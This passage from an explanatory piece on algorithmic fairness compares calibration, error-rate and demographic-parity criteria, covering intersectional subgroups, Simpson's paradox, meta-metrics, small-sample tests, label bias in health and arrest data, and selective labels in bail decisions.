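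*People are not coins*, one of several critical replies, argued in 2022 that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from the records of other people who resemble the defendant in a few respects. Hedden concedes that the rooms are unlike races, since race affects people's lives and records and a room doesn't affect a coin. The coin example still shows that a criterion isn't always necessary for fairness, because one counterexample is enough, but it doesn't show that unequal error rates are fair in court.

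*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) similarly concludes that violating calibration may be unfair in one setting and acceptable in another. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) rejects the popular idea that calibration makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. One difficulty is that each person belongs to many groups. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex, so knowing that a score of 7 means the same for Black and white defendants isn't enough to know what it means for a particular Black woman. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker criterion that every calibrated score meets and that is compatible with equalized odds. If that criterion is enough for fairness, the dilemma is less severe, and no one has to give up on error rates.

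### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against requiring equal false positive rates, using the example of a teacher who grades essays from two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 essays deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 20% of the Bs in each section should have been As. Among essays that deserved an A, 10% got a B in section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% in section 2 (4 of 10).

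Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A and got a B, complains that being in his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have applied the same rubric to the same essay. He can complain about the mistake, but not about unfairness to his section. More generally, Long argues that if a gap gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a fairness complaint based on that gap.

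Long also reverses the COMPAS case by imagining a court that uses the score to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalize false positive rates, the court would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk got money. It is hard to see how fairness could require that.

Filbert's case is easy because his essay would be the same in either section. A defendant's record might differ if he had belonged to another race, since he might have gone to a better school or met fewer police officers, so he could have good reason to prefer the other group. Long could reply that this reason lies in the schools and the policing, not in the false positive rate itself. That seems right, but a gap in false positive rates is still a useful clue to those problems. Long agrees, and adds that jailing many harmless people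 from one community can do damage that grows with the rate, which could itself justify a higher threshold for detaining people from that community.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) gives error rates a larger role. Hellman argues that equal predictive accuracy helps us decide what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how we act. In one example, a woman finds a bat in the house where her baby sleeps. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends the shots because untreated rabies is fatal. What to do depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which a calibrated score does not measure.

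Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate as a sign of how a system weighs the two mistakes. On ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman accepts that infra-marginality makes this gap misleading as evidence that someone decided wrongly flagging a Black defendant matters less. The lender with the 30% threshold weighed mistakes identically for everyone, yet its ratio is 0.6 for group C and 4 for group D.

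Hellman treats an unequal ratio as grounds for suspicion and suggests looking for two problems. The data may be wrong, for instance if arrests reflect where the police patrol, or it may be accurate but result from an earlier injustice. If Black children attended worse schools and left early, and a court counts leaving school early as a sign of risk, the court uses that injustice as a reason to treat them worse again. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

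Hedden could accept most of this, since he allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness and that the unfairness may lie in society or in how people use a score. The remaining difference matters for auditing, because someone who checks only calibration will never see the gap in error rates that Hellman wants investigated.

### A test that regulators can enforce

Any single metric also has practical advantages. If a regulator fixes the metric, the groups, the data and the passing mark in advance, a company knows what it must achieve and an outsider can check whether it did. The company can't try a dozen metrics and publish the most flattering one.

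Repeating the same test also makes trends visible. The National Institute of Justice compared people with equal PATTERN scores two years in a row, so it could report that the tool's overprediction for Black men and women had grown. If it had used a new metric each year, nobody could have told whether the tool had changed or only the metric.

These advantages also make a poor choice of metric more harmful. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* criticizes the best-known single-number test as crude, because it often flags practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. The bill never passed, but an experiment by Corbett-Davies and Goel suggests what could have gone wrong if it had.

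Researchers used the Broward County data to predict violent reoffending and supposed that a court detained everyone with a risk above 25%. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants. The researchers then made the scores for Black defendants progressively less accurate by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving everyone in a group its average score. This moved people below the threshold and lowered the false positive rate, but it matched the white rate only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The Black defendants still detained were there because of bad luck rather than because they were the most dangerous. A court could therefore have equalized false positive rates, which is half of an equal-error test, by using less information about Black defendants.

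### A calibrated score that shuts out good borrowers

Calibration is the strongest candidate for a single criterion, but a lender can satisfy it by ignoring information it could obtain.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and lends to anyone with a score under 15%. In area A, every applicant has a 10% chance of default, so the lender gives them all a score of 10%. In area B, half the applicants have a 5% chance of default and the other half have a 35% chance, so the lender gives them all the average score of 20%.

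The score is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of people with a score of 10% default, and 20% of people with a score of 20% do. But the lender refuses every safe borrower in area B, even though their risk is half that of the people it approves in area A.

For the score to be calibrated by race as well, Black and white applicants within each area must default at the same rate. Suppose they do, and that 800 of 1,000 Black applicants and 200 of 1,000 white applicants live in area B. The table compares the neighbourhood score with one that uses each applicant's income and credit history and so identifies the safe half of area B.

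| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, neighbourhood score | 200 | 800 |
| Safe borrowers in area B refused, neighbourhood score | 400 | 100 |
| Approved, individual score | 600 | 900 |
| Safe borrowers in area B refused, individual score | 0 | 0 |

Both scores are calibrated by race, so an auditor can't distinguish them by checking calibration. Comparing approval rates partly distinguishes them, since the impact ratio is 0.25 with the neighbourhood score and 0.67 with the individual one. The gap in false positive rates is also smaller with the individual score, at 24 percentage points instead of 60. But both scores leave gaps in approval rates and false positive rates, so an auditor who relied on demographic parity or equalized odds would fail both lenders.

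If the assumption about default rates were false, calibration might expose the problem. For example, if Black applicants in area B were safer than their white neighbours, a score of 20% would overstate their risk. But a lender that refuses everyone in area B never finds out who would have repaid.

Corbett-Davies and Goel, who devised the original version of this example, compare it to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. A bank could do this on purpose, giving up profit to exclude Black borrowers, or through carelessness, by leaving useful information out of its model. Courts could use the same method to favour white defendants. If the average white defendant is low-risk, giving every white defendant the average score would keep all of them out of jail, and the scores would still be calibrated.

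None of this refutes Hedden or Long, who both deny that calibration is sufficient. Long also recognizes a complaint against any procedure that exposes people to more risk of error than necessary, and the safe borrowers in area B have that complaint. To uphold it, an auditor would have to find out what else the lender could have known about them and compare the lender's score with one that used that information.

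## How group averages hide subgroups

The safe borrowers in area B were hard to spot because they were mixed with other people in each racial group. A lender can also treat members of a protected group very differently from one another without changing the group's average. In an invented example, a lender receives 100 applications from each combination of race and sex.

| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
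|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Black | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Both races | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

An auditor finds that the lender approves 60% of applicants of each race and 60% of each sex, giving it a perfect impact ratio of 1 on both comparisons. But the lender approves white women and Black men half as often as white men and Black women, so the impact ratio between these subgroups is 0.5, well below the four-fifths threshold. Neither of the usual comparisons would support a white woman's complaint, because the lender approves women as often as men and white applicants as often as Black applicants.

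### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In the paper's example, a classifier approves every Black man, every white woman and nobody else, so it approves half of each race and half of each sex. Comparing error rates doesn't reveal the problem either if the outcome is unrelated to race and sex, because the error rates are also equal for both races and both sexes.

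Researchers call the four cells intersectional subgroups because each combines two protected characteristics. A developer can produce the pattern unintentionally, because training a model to equalize the totals for race and for sex does not control the results within each cell. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes experiments from 2019 in which common methods for repairing bias often met their targets for single characteristics but left substantial gaps between intersectional subgroups.

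Merging groups can also hide disparities, even with a single characteristic such as race. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants, 40% of Black applicants and 80% of Asian applicants, with equal numbers of Black and Asian applicants. The approval rate is then 60% for both white and non-white applicants. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, criticize forcing data into two categories, which is common because most fairness metrics assume only two.

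Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical because each new characteristic at least doubles the number of combinations, while the number of people in the data stays the same. With d yes-or-no characteristics there are 2^d combinations, so three characteristics give 8 and ten give 1,024. With ten characteristics, a lender with 10,000 applicants would have fewer than ten people per combination on average.

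An auditor can't demand parity for every conceivable group either, because any imperfect model would fail the test for the group of everyone it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups defined by simple rules based on protected characteristics. They also multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population. White women in the table are 25% of applicants, and their approval rate is 20 points below the overall rate, so their weighted gap is 0.25 × 20 = 5 points.

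Weighting each subgroup's gap by its share of applicants keeps a model from failing a fairness test because of bad luck among a few people, but it can also hide very bad treatment of a small group. If a lender with a 60% approval rate refused everyone in a subgroup that made up 1% of its applicants, the weighted gap would be only 0.6 points. A 2-point gap affecting half of all applicants would have a weighted value of 1 point, and so would look worse.

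Even with a limited set of groups, finding the worst-treated one can be hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is equivalent to a known machine learning problem, which here means predicting the lender's decisions from protected characteristics alone. Guessing "approved" for all 400 applicants in the table would be right 60% of the time. Guessing "approved" only for white men and Black women would be right 70% of the time, and this more accurate rule identifies the groups that the lender treats differently. No efficient method is guaranteed to find such a rule in every case, but in practice ordinary learning algorithms often can, and the team used them on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes.

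### Simpson's paradox

Splitting the data doesn't always uncover a hidden disparity. Sometimes it makes a visible one disappear or reverse, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. According to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, the university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. The gap was wider in six of the departments, as shown in the figures below from the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*.

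| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments but a much lower rate overall. This happened because 51% of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions, and each department's admission rates had stayed the same, the overall rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women.

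Nearly all of women's 4-point advantage comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. Without that department, the same calculation gives a rate of about 33% for both men and women. The figures therefore give good reason to doubt that these departments favoured men, but much weaker reason to think that they favoured women.

The split by department may also not be the right one. If the university had kept some departments small because women applied to them, or if teachers had steered women away from departments with more places, the totals would have been a better guide to discrimination than the departmental rates. Grazioso and colleagues warn that controlling for a proxy for a protected characteristic can hide a disparity. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) argue that judging fairness from correlations has many pitfalls, and test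 causal hypotheses instead. An auditor who splits by department has to decide whether applicants' choice of department is a fair explanation for the gap. This doubt doesn't apply to the lender's table, because neither race nor sex could justify the difference between its cells.

### From many gaps to one score

An auditor who has measured every subgroup still has many pairs to compare. Four subgroups make six pairs, and ten make 45. Companies and regulators usually want one score, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining the gaps. Monnier, George and colleagues call this rule a meta-metric in *Beyond Base Metric* (2026), presented at the FAccT conference on algorithmic fairness.

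The rule has up to three parts. The auditor compares each subgroup either with every other subgroup or with the average. They can also give some gaps more weight, such as those that affect more people. Then they combine the gaps by taking the largest, adding them up, or counting how many exceed a limit. The next table applies four such rules to three invented lenders. Lender 1 is the lender above, with its cells in a different order.

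| | Approval rates in the four cells | Largest gap | Average gap | Variance | Pairs more than 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | 80%, 80%, 40%, 40% | 40 | 26.7 | 400 | 4 of 6 |
| Lender 2 | 80%, 80%, 80%, 40% | 40 | 20.0 | 300 | 3 of 6 |
| Lender 3 | 80%, 65%, 55%, 40% | 40 | 21.7 | 212.5 | 5 of 6 |

The three lenders are equally unfair when measured by the largest gap. Lender 2 is the fairest by the average gap, although it singles out one subgroup for bad treatment. Lender 3 is the fairest by variance but the least fair by the number of pairs that are more than 10 points apart.

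Monnier and colleagues found that most work on intersectional fairness uses the largest gap, usually without discussing alternatives. To see whether the choice matters with real data, they trained seven models on the Adult dataset, American census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided people into ten subgroups by sex and race, calculated the share of high earners in each subgroup that each model correctly identified, and then ranked the models with a range of meta-metrics.

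The fairness rankings contradicted each other. A support vector classifier with an RBF kernel ranked fairest by largest gap between subgroups, because its largest gap was smaller than any other model's. It ranked most biased under every rule that counted gaps above a limit, because more of its subgroups were far apart. A decision tree did badly on rules that added up the gaps, yet it ranked fairest when the team counted pairs more than 20 points apart.

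Each of the seven models ranked first on at least one meta-metric. That should worry anyone who lets a vendor choose the meta-metric, because the vendor could have presented any of them as the fairest.

Meta-metrics disagree more as the number of subgroups grows. The team generated 1,000 random sets of rates for four subgroups and 1,000 for eight, ranked them with different meta-metrics, and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With four subgroups, the correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. With eight, they ranged from 0.49 to 0.79. At 0.49, two meta-metrics disagree about which of two sets of rates is fairer in roughly a quarter of comparisons. Real models don't produce random rates, so these figures are better evidence of the trend than of how often auditors would disagree in practice.

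Monnier and colleagues recommend choosing the rule to suit the harm. For a score like COMPAS, where a false positive can put someone in jail, they suggest counting the pairs of subgroups whose false positive rates are very far apart. For broad inequality in income, they suggest adding up all the gaps, including small ones. This is sensible if people choose the rule before they see the results.

### When a gap may be chance

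The largest gap can also mislead because it often involves a very small subgroup whose rate is mostly luck. If a lender gave every applicant the same 60% chance of approval, and an auditor divided the applicants into ten subgroups of 50, the highest and lowest approval rates would differ by about 21 points on average, purely by chance. With 5,000 people in each subgroup, they would differ by about 2 points.

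To find out how much of a particular gap could be luck, an auditor can calculate a confidence interval. Suppose a lender approves 19 of the 50 applicants in one subgroup (38%) and 475 of the other 950 (50%). The 95% interval for the gap is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. Here that gives

−12 ± 1.96 × 7.05 = −12 ± 13.8 points

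The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from a 26-point disadvantage to a 2-point advantage. The lender fails both usual tests, with a gap above 10 points and an impact ratio of 0.76, but 50 applicants are too few to show that it treats the subgroup worse. With a hundred times as many people and the same rates, the interval would narrow to a disadvantage of 10.6 to 13.4 points, and chance would no longer be a credible explanation.

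Ferrara's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes replacing the fixed passing line with a test that adapts to the subgroup's size. The test comes from *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025). The auditor first counts the approvals and refusals inside the subgroup and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses the formula above and reports a violation when the interval excludes zero.

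The formula is unreliable for small counts, such as the 19 approvals in the example, so the auditor switches to a Bayesian method. The auditor first assumes that all possible rates are equally plausible, then updates that assumption with the four counts. A computer draws many plausible sets of rates, calculates the gap in each, and keeps the middle 95% of the gaps. For the lender, this range runs from about 25 points of disadvantage to 2 points of advantage, so the auditor again reports no violation.

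Some subgroups are too small for any gap to count as evidence. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when a system refuses 30% of people overall, it must refuse at least 6 people in a subgroup of 10 before the test shows a disadvantage. When it refuses 50% overall, it must refuse at least 9 of the 10. When it refuses 90%, the subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, because even a fair system with that refusal rate would have a 2.5% chance (0.9^35) of refusing 35 people in a row. By the same reasoning, a firm that hires 2% of its applicants could reject 182 members of a subgroup in a row without failing the test.

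The researchers tried the method on the COMPAS and Adult data, randomly splitting each dataset into training and test sets 20 times. For one small subgroup in the COMPAS data, a fixed limit of 10 points would have flagged a violation in about half of the splits, depending only on who was in the test set, while the new test gave the same result every time. For a large subgroup in the Adult data, the fixed limit missed a smaller gap that the new test detected.

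Ferrara and colleagues also object that Kearns and colleagues' weighting neglects small subgroups. Their own test doesn't solve this problem, because a subgroup that is too small will pass however badly the system treats it. An auditor should therefore report the whole interval and shouldn't treat a pass as proof of fairness. False alarms are also possible. The COMPAS data has six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes, which makes 36 subgroups. If an auditor tested each one at the usual 5% level, a perfectly fair system would fail in about two of them on average.

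### Biases that cancel each other out

Differences between groups can also cancel across a model's features. Suppose a lender's score adds points for years at the same address and years in the same job. Compared with the average applicant, members of group A get on average 10 more points for their address and 10 fewer for their job, and the reverse is true for group B. If total scores vary in the same way around the average in both groups, the groups have the same distribution of scores and the same approval rate. The model then satisfies demographic parity despite the differences between the groups in both features.

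Ferrara's thesis calls this kind of difference explanation disparity. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023), which Ferrara co-wrote, introduced the method for detecting it. The method compares the reasons for the predictions instead of the predictions themselves. It uses Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features that produced it. For a score that adds up points, a feature's Shapley value is the number of points it gave the applicant minus the number it gives on average.

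They then train a second model, the "inspector", to predict each person's group from these values alone. If the values have the same distribution in both groups, the inspector can do no better than chance and its AUC is 0.5. A clearly higher AUC means the model's features work differently for the two groups. With the invented lender, the inspector would often be right if it predicted "group A" for anyone who got more points than average for their address and fewer for their job.

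This test is stricter than demographic parity. A prediction is the sum of its Shapley values plus a constant, so if the values have the same distribution in both groups, the predictions must too. But the predictions can have the same distribution when the Shapley values don't, as with the lender's score. Mougan and colleagues also ran the inspector on American census data about income, comparing every pair of racial groups. The inspector distinguished the groups better from the Shapley values than a similar model did from the predictions, and education contributed strongly to the difference.

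Mougan and colleagues call their criterion "equal treatment", which is misleading because a model that counts education in the same way for everyone will still fail it if one group has had less schooling. The invented lender doesn't directly discriminate, since it gives any two applicants with the same file the same score, whatever their group. But the disparity is worth knowing about, because equal approval rates that depend on two opposite differences are fragile. If the lender stopped counting years at the same address, group A's average score would fall 20 points behind group B's.

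## When the recorded outcome is itself skewed

Equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all compare a system's decisions or scores with the recorded outcome, or label, however finely an auditor divides people into groups. That label is often only a stand-in for what people care about, as an arrest is for a crime. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour, the label is skewed, a problem called label bias. Developers then build the score from skewed outcomes, and auditors test it against the same skewed outcomes.

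### Equal behaviour, unequal arrests

In an invented example, groups E and F have 1,000 people each, and 300 people in each group reoffend. The police catch 60% of the reoffenders in group E, which they patrol more, and 40% of those in group F, so the recorded reoffending rates are 18% and 12%.

In a hypothetical example, a score predicts arrests perfectly. It flags the 180 people in group E and the 120 in group F whom the police will arrest. An auditor who checks the flags against arrests finds no errors in either group, so the score passes equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. If the auditor could check the flags against behaviour, the score would miss 40% of the reoffenders in group E and 60% of those in group F. Demographic parity does show a difference, because it ignores the label, but the difference looks small. In group E, 82% of people avoid a flag, compared with 88%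 in group F, which gives an impact ratio of 0.93. Demographic parity would show the same gap if group E really did reoffend more.

A skewed label can also make a fair score fail. Suppose each group contains 400 people with a 60% chance of reoffending and 600 with a 10% chance, and a tool flags the 400 higher-risk people in each group.

| | Group E, by arrests | Group F, by arrests | Group E, by behaviour | Group F, by behaviour |
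|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 18% | 12% | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 35% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 36% | 24% | 60% | 60% |

The tool treats the groups identically, but an auditor with arrest data sees that flags are right more often for group E and that group F has more false positives. The tool therefore seems too easy on group E, which the police watch more closely.

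The obvious fix is to recalibrate the score to arrests, which gives higher-risk people a score of 36% in group E and 24% in group F. A judge who detains everyone above 30% then jails all 400 higher-risk people in group E and none in group F, even though both groups of higher-risk people behave the same way. The score is now perfectly calibrated to arrests. Demographic parity and equalized odds would both show large gaps, but a defender of the score could attribute those gaps to the different base rates, using the argument for a single threshold. That argument depends on accurate estimates of risk, and these scores are accurate only about the risk of arrest.

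Joshua Loftus and colleagues point out in a 2018 paper, included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that a classifier can satisfy calibration or equalized odds and still preserve a bias that is already in the outcome.

### Health costs in place of health needs

Label bias is usually hard to prove because nobody has a better record to compare the label with. The clearest documented case comes from health care, where researchers had such a record.

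American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software predicted a patient's medical costs from their insurance claims in the previous year, without using their race. Patients whose predicted costs were in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. For the rest of the top 45%, the patient's own doctor considered whether to enrol them.

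The software was nearly fair when judged by costs. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Demographic parity wouldn't have revealed any harm to Black patients either, since they were 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically.

The scores were far from fair when judged by patients' health. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

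The two results fit together because the hospital's Black patients got less care for the same illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the spending on them went to specialists and inpatient surgery, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to appointments, and that trust in doctors and doctors' biases also matter. They cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of cost will, on average, rank Black patients below equally sick white patients.

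The researchers simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known figure, but the simulation used how sick each patient actually was that year, which can't be known in advance. The figure is therefore a better measure of the size of the problem than a prediction of what a new label would achieve.

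The researchers tested new labels by training three models in the same way on the same kind of data, again without race, and changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
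| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which is a real drawback only if the programme exists to save money rather than to help the sick.

Doctors did little to correct the software. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random from groups of patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health from the same groups, the share would have been 26.9%.

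The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They kept the rest of the model as it was and added no fairness constraint.

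Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too. A doctor can only diagnose a patient who comes in, and the Black patients averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for the white patients. If some of the Black patients' illnesses went unrecorded, the true gap in health was wider than the one in the study.

### Arrests and offending

A hospital can test a patient's blood, but a court has no comparable way to find out who reoffended.

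How badly arrests misstate offending depends on the crime. Police mostly discover drug possession by searching people, so arrests for it depend heavily on whom they search. National surveys have long found that Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at broadly similar rates, yet police arrest Black Americans for drug offences much more often. Robbery and assault, by contrast, have victims who can call the police and describe the attacker. The Bureau of Justice Statistics compared arrests in 2018 with the descriptions victims gave in its national survey. For serious nonfatal violence, Black and white people each made up roughly the same share of those arrested as of the offenders victims described. National totals can't rule out skewed arrests in a particular city, but they suggest that a score trained on arrests for violence has a less distorted label than one trained on arrests for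 any offence.

PATTERN's general tools use the broader label, and they overestimate Black men's risk of rearrest compared with white men's. If the police are also quicker to arrest Black men for the same conduct, the tools overestimate Black men's risk of reoffending by even more.

The recorded outcome can also change when people's behaviour doesn't. The National Institute of Justice warned that the pandemic and the civil unrest of 2020 may have changed policing and arrest patterns, which would affect the recorded outcomes of people who left prison around that time. It also acknowledges that analysts often can't tell whether a difference between groups in this data is real or a result of bias.

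One proposed remedy, which the Justice Department has been considering, is to have PATTERN predict new convictions instead of new arrests. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *FBOP Partners with UC Berkeley* (2023) describes a project in which professors and students would help the Bureau analyse criminal histories beyond rearrest. In August 2024, the National Institute of Justice said that using convictions might reduce some of the racial differences in the tool's predictions.

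The change had not happened by January 2026, when GAO reported that the department's definition of recidivism still counted new arrests. The Attorney General's 2023 report on the First Step Act had relayed calls for a better measure, but the requirement to send Congress such a report every year expired in 2025, according to GAO.

Using convictions instead of arrests would fix only part of the problem. It would leave out people arrested on weak evidence, which matters if officers make more weak arrests in one group. But it wouldn't add the offenders whom the police never caught. If courts convicted half of the people arrested in each group, the recorded rates for groups E and F would fall from 18% and 12% to 9% and 6%, and group E would still look one and a half times as risky as group F. Prosecutors and judges could also add their own biases.

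### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Some labels are missing, and the decision determines which ones. A lender sees repayment only for the loans it approves, and a court sees misconduct before trial only among the people it releases. Researchers call these selective labels.

Missing outcomes can hide the very people a fairness metric should protect. Imagine a lender with two groups of applicants, G and H. Each has 500 people with a 10% chance of default and 500 with a 30% chance. The lender approves everyone in group G but only the safer half of group H. It has refused 350 people in group H who would have repaid, or 44% of the group's good payers, and none in group G. Its repayment records omit those 350 people and show only that 20% of borrowers in group G defaulted and 10% of those in group H. A careful auditor might guess that group H faced a stricter standard, but couldn't calculate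 the false positive rate. To learn the missing outcomes, the lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse, ideally chosen at random.

Courts can't easily run that experiment, but the way they assign judges sometimes partly approximates it. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used judge assignment to study 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in risk, so they wanted to compare defendants who would have behaved alike if released. They counted a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended as misconduct.

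The missing outcomes make each group's true risk very uncertain. Of all the white defendants, 20.4% were released and then committed misconduct. The group's true risk is 20.4% if none of the detained white defendants would have committed misconduct, and 43.7% if all of them would have. For Black defendants, the range is 23.1% to 53.6%.

To narrow these ranges, the researchers used the fact that judges rotate through court shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is largely a matter of chance. Judges who work the same shifts see similar defendants, but some release many more of them than others. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the average risk. No judge does, but several come fairly close. For each race, the researchers plotted judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the people they released, and extended the curve to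 a release rate of 100%. Their main estimates of average risk were 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

Once the average risk is known, the rest is arithmetic. The release rate among people who would have stayed out of trouble is

(share released − share released who then committed misconduct) / (1 − average risk)

For white defendants this is (76.7 − 20.4) / 65.4, or 86%. The table applies the same method to the city's overall figures. This simplifies the researchers' calculation, which also adjusts for the court and time of each hearing.

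| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Released, then committed misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Estimated average risk | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate, those who would behave | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate, those who would not | 59% | 53% |

The last two rows show the comparison that equalized odds requires, and white defendants fare better in both. The average of the two gaps, weighted by how common misconduct is overall, is about 4.7 percentage points.

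With the adjustments, Arnold and colleagues estimate the gap at 4.2 points. That is 62% of the 6.8-point difference in release rates that remained after they adjusted for court and time, and they attribute the other 38% to differences in risk. The 62% is their most conservative estimate, and two other ways of extending the curve gave 79%. About 87% of judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Closing the gap would have required the city's judges to release roughly 2,600 more Black defendants a year.

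The result depends on a guess about people whom even lenient judges detained, but the guess would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. With white defendants' risk at 34.6%, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6% for the gap to disappear. That is close to the highest value consistent with the data, and it would require nearly all of the detained Black defendants to have committed misconduct if released.

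The method recovers missing labels but doesn't correct skewed ones. Arnold and colleagues say that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could account for some of the difference in measured risk, and that finding no gap would not have shown that release decisions were free of such influences. If the police were more likely to rearrest Black defendants for the same conduct, the true gap between people who behaved alike was probably larger than 4.2 points. New York law, unlike that of most states, told judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court, which doesn't depend on where the police patrol. The main finding held when the researchers varied their definition of misconduct.

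## How discrimination in earlier decisions escapes the metric

An accurate record can still carry old discrimination into a new decision. If employers in a town have always laid off members of one racial group first, those people have shorter work histories. A lender that counts years of work will refuse more of them without looking at their race, and an auditor who searches its data for mistakes won't find any.

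Economists have mostly measured discrimination by comparing people whose files match. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) add a way to measure how discrimination elsewhere affected those files. They define "total discrimination" as the disparity between equally qualified people from different groups. Part of it is direct discrimination, which is different treatment because of group membership when everything else the decision-maker sees is equal. The rest is systemic discrimination, which results from discrimination in other decisions.

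### A race-blind rule with a 20-point gap

Suppose a lender approves everyone who has had two years of steady work, refuses everyone else, and never learns an applicant's race. Suppose also that local employers have long favoured group J over group K, so 70% of the group J applicants who would reliably repay have two years of steady work, compared with 50% in group K.

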